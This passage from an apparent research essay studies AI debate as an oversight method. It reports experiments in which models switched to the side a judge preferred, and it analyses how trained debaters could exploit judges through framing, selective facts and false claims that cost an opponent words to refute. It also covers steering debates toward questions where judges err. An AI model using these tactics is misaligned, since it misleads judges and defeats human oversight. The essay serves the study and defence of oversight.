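A smaller experiment tried to isolate the effect of values. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 Americans whether the government should spend more or less on defence. Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots and answered again on an eight-point scale. The chatbots used the same budget facts, but one was neutral, one favoured higher spending, and one favoured cuts by appealing to fiscal responsibility and domestic priorities such as education and health care.

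Compared with the neutral chatbot, each of the other two moved people's answers towards its own position. The results depended on people's politics. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. Some ended up further from the chatbot's position than when they started.

Wise and colleagues conclude that a value frame can influence people without any misinformation. Critics of debate worry about this possibility, but the study's design cannot isolate the effect of the values themselves. The persuasive chatbots differed from the neutral one both in appealing to values and in pushing for a particular answer, and no chatbot argued for cuts using the same facts without the appeal to values. The money that cuts would free for education is also a relevant consideration, so some people may have responded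 to a reason rather than to its presentation.

The study was exploratory and covered a single issue. The analysis excluded more than a third of the 514 recruits because of connection errors, short conversations or unfinished surveys.

These results are compatible with the poor performance of moral reframing in the larger study. A value frame can persuade people and still be less effective than supplying more facts. It may also work well on people who share the value and badly on others, which would make its average effect small. Training against many different judges would then discourage strong value frames, while a debater trained against a single judge could learn which values that judge holds.

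Wise and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models changed people's opinions and how they divided a budget. The models showed their bias through different frames, such as security or fairness, more than through different persuasive techniques.

Models that are only prompted to debate do not seem to concentrate on one value. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, AI-generated debates expressed at least as many values as human debates on the same topics, but individual AI speeches divided their emphasis among more values than human speeches did. Training might teach debaters to focus on one value if judges rewarded it, but the study did not measure which speeches persuaded people.

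### Choosing the side the judge prefers

Debate experiments usually assign each debater a side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead let models choose which side of a subjective question to defend. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to obey the law.

The researchers first asked four models for their own answers, repeating and rewording each question. They then described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's answer. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to switch to the side the judge would prefer, whether or not they expected an opponent.

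This is sycophancy in the choice of position, before any argument begins. The models showed this habit without being trained to win debates, and training on verdicts could strengthen it. The habit is also a problem if debaters choose their own sides, because both may choose the one the judge prefers and leave the other without an advocate. The experiment avoided this by automatically giving the second model the opposing side.

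Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The researchers told it to be objective and did not give it the outlook they had described to the debaters. Models won more often when they defended their original answers. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Another explanation is that the judge already agreed with those answers, since chatbots often have similar views on moral questions. This is more plausible because GPT-5 rated the arguments a model wrote against its own view as better than the ones it wrote in favor, especially in clarity and relevance. If those ratings are right, the judge's verdicts depended on something besides argument quality. However, only GPT-5 rated the arguments in this comparison, and it may have its own biases.

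The preparation for the experiment also provides some evidence about equivalency framing. The researchers began with 300 questions and discarded any that at least one of the four models answered inconsistently after rewording, which left only 145. Language models' moral judgments can evidently be sensitive to wording even when nobody is trying to influence them. The debates therefore covered the questions where wording had affected the models least, and a judge might be easier to sway on the discarded ones.

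When debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the one who spoke second, whose final description of the dilemma went unanswered.

### When many facts amount to selective emphasis

These experiments support two different predictions about trained debaters. One is that training would reward raising relevant considerations more than framing them. The most effective prompt asked for evidence, explicit moral reframing did poorly, and champion debaters lost to models that could provide more information. If judges respond in the same way, debaters would mainly learn to present more facts, which might leave judges better informed.

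The other prediction is that debaters would learn to use facts as a form of framing. The unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation, while a professional debater's list of at most seven key points covered most of what members of the public said about a topic. Many of the models' claims must therefore have added detail to the same few considerations. This detail can be useful, because the case for a policy may depend on how large its effects are, but the speaker can also choose which considerations get the most of it.

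Suppose a model arguing for a rent freeze gives twenty accurate figures about rising rents, evictions and long commutes but omits the effect on new construction. Each figure is relevant and may be new to the judge, so the speech would pass the addition test. The judge would know more about the question but still have a distorted picture of it.

Whether this counts as framing exploitation depends partly on why additional claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might add some weight, that more claims might make it likelier that one suits the person, or that people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. In the last case, the judge would be responding to presentation. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, which suggests that people were not simply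 learning from good evidence.

The first prediction is better supported as an account of how current models persuade people when instructed to use a particular method than as an account of what models would learn through training. The reward model's gains are the most relevant evidence about training, and the increase in claims seems to explain only a minority of those gains.

The lack of an opponent limits both predictions. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, notes that the democratic ideal of persuasion works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. In a debate about the rent freeze, the other side would have good reason to mention construction. Both debaters could also supply long lists of facts, so having the longer list might no longer be an advantage. Evidence on competing political frames suggests that repeating a weak point would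 not restore that advantage.

False claims may be harder to counter when they take longer to refute than to make. In a debate with 300 words per side, where making a claim takes 30 words and refuting one takes 60, a debater could make ten claims, three of them false. Its opponent would need 180 words to refute those three, leaving room for only four claims of its own. False claims could then help a debater win even if judges find them no more convincing than true ones, because refuting them uses up the opponent's words. The tactic would fail if one exposed falsehood made the judge distrust the other nine claims. True but selective claims would be safer, because an opponent can put them in context but cannot show that they are false.

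## How to test for learned framing and what could stop it from paying

Researchers have trained debaters and measured how framing affects judges, but nobody appears to have done both on value questions. A single experiment could do both by training debaters on value questions, having independent editors rewrite the speeches in neutral language, and showing the original and rewritten versions to different judges. If the editors kept every consideration, any difference in the verdicts would come from presentation.

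Researchers could run the experiment without knowing the correct verdicts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses a study with the same advantage. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded either White or African American, and the names changed how likely employers were to respond. Because the names should not have mattered, the study could show bias without anyone knowing which applicants deserved a reply.

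### Rewriting the speeches

A debater would train by self-play on a few hundred questions, such as whether the state should ban homeschooling, and then debate new questions against the model as it was before training. Editors who did not know which debater had been trained would rewrite both sides' speeches. They would keep every consideration, figure and source, but replace loaded words and state each statistic both ways, so that "200 saved" became "200 saved and 400 dead". Each judge would read either the original or the rewritten version of one debate.

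Suppose, using invented numbers, that training raises the debater's win rate against its untrained self from 50% to 70%, and that neutral rewriting lowers it to 62%. Presentation then accounts for 8 of the 20 points gained, or 40%.

The editors have to rewrite the untrained speeches too, because the model could already write persuasively before training. The results for each combination might look like this:

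| Trained debater's speeches | Untrained debater's speeches | Trained debater wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 70% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 62% |
| Neutral | Original | 58% |
| Original | Neutral | 74% |

If the editors rewrote only the trained debater's speeches, they would overstate how much presentation contributed to the gain. The debater's win rate would fall by 12 points, or 60% of the gain, but 4 of those points come from persuasive wording that the model already used before training.

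People other than the editors should list the considerations in each version without knowing which is the original. If the rewrite dropped one, the win rate might have fallen because a reason was missing. Stories will be the hardest to rewrite without losing a consideration, because a vivid speech about a tenant evicted twice in a year also tells the judge something about what evictions do. The editors should also paraphrase some speeches while keeping their framing, to check whether judges are just reacting to the editors' prose.

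Each debater should argue both sides of every question and speak first half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* offers useful precedents. Its debaters wrote each round simultaneously, and the researchers presented every debate in both orders. They also recorded judges' beliefs beforehand and hid those beliefs from the debaters.

By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing 70% from 62% takes about 550 verdicts on each version, spread over many questions. Even then, the estimated 8-point difference could be off by nearly 6 points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to 2 points would take about 4,300 verdicts on each version.

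These experiments are affordable. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people, paying $15 for sessions of about an hour. At that rate, each verdict costs $2.50 if a debate takes ten minutes to judge. Judges would cost about $2,750 for the smaller experiment and about $21,500 for the larger one, and the editors and training would cost extra.

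### When both debaters are trained

When two copies of the trained model debate each other, each wins half the time however editors change the speeches, so researchers would have to look at which position wins. If 60% of judges favour banning homeschooling after the original speeches and 50% after the neutral versions, presentation has moved the verdict by ten percentage points despite a capable opponent.

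Small differences between versions of a debate would mean little, because with 100 judges for each version, chance alone would produce an average difference of nearly 6 percentage points. The researchers would therefore need to know how much two groups of judges differ when both read the same version.

This comparison would test the view that a capable opponent makes framing useless. If so, rewriting should barely change which position wins, even if both debaters frame the issue in every speech. The researchers could add the endorsement test, despite its weaknesses, to examine whether the reframing was legitimate, by showing judges the other version after the verdict. They could also repeat the comparison with copies of the model saved at several points in training, to see whether the share due to presentation grows.

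### What neutral wording leaves in place

Editors who reword a speech in neutral language but keep all its considerations don't add the ones it left out. The earlier speech for a rent freeze never mentioned new construction, so it would be just as one-sided in neutral language. To detect selective emphasis, researchers would need people who disagree about the question to list the considerations before the debates. The researchers could then record which ones each debater mentions, how many words it gives to each, and how both change during training.

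They could also measure how much the omissions matter by giving another group of judges the neutral speeches with a short note stating any listed considerations that neither side had raised. If the trained debater's win rate fell from 62% to 57%, selection would account for another 5 of the 20 points, leaving 7 for better considerations. Some of those 5 points might only reflect the untrained opponent's weakness, since a trained opponent might have raised the missing considerations itself.

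The list would have its own biases and would leave out any good consideration that only a debater thought of. Someone would have to decide whether each new consideration was relevant, preferably without knowing which side raised it.

### Judges have to face debaters who know how to win

In 2019, AI systems were far from able to debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed studying human judges with people playing the debaters. Language models can now take that role, but their argument that researchers must train the debaters before measuring the judges still applies. A judge who resists ordinary speeches may be swayed by speeches selected because they win. If the debaters are unpractised, the honest ones could win an experiment only because their opponents haven't learned to mislead well.

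Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias may reach unbiased verdicts, but one who likes hearing the bias confirmed may reward increasingly biased debates. They therefore suspect that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, though they call this an intuition and say the threshold could differ widely between questions. The same person might be a good enough judge of debates about zoning but not of debates about immigration.

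Researchers still know little about how sensitive human judges are to framing. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including contested values and biased, context-sensitive judgement. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by an overlapping group, notes that researchers have rarely applied findings on anchoring and similar effects to how people evaluate open-ended text. Most of the remedies below therefore rest more on plausible mechanisms than on direct tests.

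### Changing the rules of the debate

Word limits take the least effort of any remedy, since they save the judge time. They remove the advantage of length, which let critics win almost every debate in Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted runs. But a short speech has to leave more out, which gives a debater an excuse for selective emphasis and its opponent less room to correct it.

Simultaneous closing statements are also very easy to add. They ensure that neither debater alone can save a frame for a final turn that the opponent cannot answer. However, neither closing statement gets a reply, so both debaters may save their best frames for it. A rule against new material would keep out new facts, but judges might not notice a new frame.

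Penalizing spurious claims, meaning false or irrelevant ones, could remove the incentive to make them. Suppose a spurious claim raises a debater's chance of winning by 2 percentage points and a checker catches 60% of such claims. The penalty for each one caught must then exceed about 3.3 points of reward to outweigh the gain. If the checker also wrongly flags one sound claim in twenty, the debater loses about 0.17 points on average for each sound claim it makes, which discourages it from raising minor considerations.

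Such penalties might not make debaters much less persuasive, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims gave no extra advantage. They could also discourage irrelevant opening numbers, but they would not affect true statements in slanted language. If the checker penalised slanted language too, it would become a second judge for debaters to exploit.

A more direct approach is to reward debaters with the average verdict of judges who read differently framed versions of the same debate. In the worked example, basing half the reward on the neutral version would cut presentation's contribution from 8 points to 4. This helps most with equivalency framing, whose effect shrank in Druckman's experiments when people saw both wordings. An emphasis frame may have no neutral version that everyone accepts.

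This method requires at least twice as many verdicts, plus the rewriting. Human editors could not keep up with self-play, so a model would have to rewrite the speeches during training. Debaters could then learn to use framing that the model fails to remove, for example by presenting a slanted comparison as if it were a separate consideration.

Cross-examination targets words that change meaning during a debate. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, earlier human experiments at OpenAI showed that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language. Researchers proposed letting a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. If the opponent first used "harm" to mean physical injury and later counted a narrow education as harm, the earlier copy's answer would expose the switch.

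It is easy to save a copy of an AI debater and cross-examine it later. People cannot be restored to an earlier state of mind, and recent human debate experiments have not used this method. Cross-examination also detects only inconsistency, so it would miss a change of emphasis.

### Changing how judges decide

Judges could use a rubric to score each consideration separately before choosing a winner, which might keep a vivid opening from dominating the verdict. Under a stricter version, they would state how much liberty and safety matter before reading anything. That would limit emphasis framing, but it would also prevent a judge from learning that one of the values deserved more weight. Whoever wrote the rubric would also be choosing what to emphasize.

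Irving and Askell suggest looking for "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who predict world events better than many professionals. Brief training in probability improved people's forecasts even a year or two later, so judges might also benefit from training. But unlike forecasters, who eventually find out what happened, judges of a debate about homeschooling never learn which verdict was right.

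Having people judge both a debate and a reworded version of it could provide some feedback on their judging. If they tend to reach different verdicts on the two versions, their judging depends too much on wording. But someone who always votes for liberty would pass this test. A good judge should also change the verdict when a debate gains a strong new consideration, so it is necessary to test for that too.

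Irving and Askell also raise the possibility of restricting debaters to calm, factual statements. They add that people might, counterintuitively, judge emotional debates better.

An AI assistant could warn judges about frames. Shi and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, although their tasks had reference answers and did not involve debate. They compared the majority answers of three people with and without AI help. On questions that a model got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with one form of help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with another. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better on the questions that the model got right.

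The first method showed people up to three candidate answers in random order, with reasons for each. When the model's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. The comparisons were not randomised, so the help may not explain the whole difference. Still, a judge who relies on an assistant to identify frames may miss the same ones the assistant misses.

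### When a jury would help

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues also examined judge hacking, showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and arguing on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. This protection against framing depends on jurors reacting differently to the same frame.

In the earlier example, where a frame made every juror 8.6 percentage points more likely to favour one side, seven-person juries chose that side 68% of the time. If the frame instead made four jurors more likely to favour that side and the other three less likely, by the same amount, the side would win only 53% of the time.

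Recruiting jurors of different ages or political parties would not guarantee that they respond to frames differently, since they might all react the same way to a description of a loss. Researchers would have to choose jurors partly by how they respond to frames. Debaters would also adapt by looking for frames that appeal to four of the seven jurors.

Having people vote raised accuracy in Carro and colleagues' factual debates, but letting jurors discuss may be risky. In their panels of similar model judges, minority jurors who were right gave in more often than minority jurors who were wrong, even when those who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Jurors who vote separately avoid this pressure.

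Juries are expensive if people supply the verdicts used in training. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a highly capable system might require millions to tens of millions of short interactions with thousands to tens of thousands of people. If each judge were paid $2.50 per verdict, a million verdicts would cost $2.5 million with single judges and $17.5 million with juries of seven. Developers would probably use human juries to check a model judge rather than to decide every training debate.

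### Allowing for a small fraction of errors

All of these remedies try to make judges' errors rarer or less useful to debaters. Developers would also need to know how many errors remain. Good human input is one of the main assumptions in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched at UK AISI. Random errors should average out during training, but systematic errors, including those caused by claims that play on biases or emotions, must stay below some limit. Since a model would usually stand in for the human judges, it must also imitate them without adding many systematic errors.

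UK AISI expects this to be among the hardest parts of the case and suggests holding trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, though success there might not carry over to other subjects. In other subjects, they could check whether verdicts seem reasonable or show known biases, but this would miss unknown biases. No one knows what level of systematic error would be low enough.

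A separate proposal from UK AISI would make debate tolerate a small fraction of errors. It assumes that judges answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, without anyone knowing which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob chooses a rule R that picks out certain questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with his own. He has to satisfy

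Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε,

where x is a question drawn from some agreed distribution. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives whichever small set of answers Bob overrules. If judges wrongly accept a certain slanted comparison, for example, Bob can cancel their approval and Alice must find support elsewhere.

The protocol saves a copy of Bob at the start and asks it about each question as it comes up, because listing every question that Bob might overrule would be impossible. Sampling questions from the agreed distribution shows whether the copy overrules too many.

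Framing is hard for this scheme to handle because the errors it causes are systematic and debaters can choose which questions they affect. Suppose judges are wrong about 2% of the questions they are ordinarily asked, and trained debaters learn to steer half of their debates towards those questions. The judges would then be wrong in half of the debates, even though their error rate on ordinary questions was still 2%. UK AISI points out this gap between the questions people normally receive and those trained debaters produce.

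Both ways of measuring the 2% have a problem. If the limit applies to ordinary questions, Bob can overrule the judge on every question where framing works, but he can also block sound arguments on those questions. Questions that weigh liberty against safety may be a tiny fraction of all questions and still decide every debate about permitting a rally, so Alice might never win one. If the limit applies to the questions that debaters actually produce, the assumption that judges rarely err is false.

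A commenter asked how anyone could verify ε without correct answers. The replies suggested comparing judges with larger, more expert teams given more time, or raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it slightly. On a value question, the larger team may be just as divided as the judges. The second method finds a value of ε at which the system is still useful, but the system may not be safe at that value.

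Developers could avoid these difficulties by not using debate on value questions. Irving and Askell describe giving up on some questions as their most powerful intervention, and UK AISI's safety case excludes value judgements. But this boundary may be hard to maintain, because the system in that safety case would help developers prioritise research, and priorities depend partly on which harms people consider worst.

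UK AISI's research agenda also calls for experiments with people on how small changes to the input affect the outcome of oversight methods such as debate. Neutral rewriting would be one such experiment. Using the questions and speeches that trained debaters produce, it could estimate how often wording alone decides the verdict. It could not show which verdicts were wrong.
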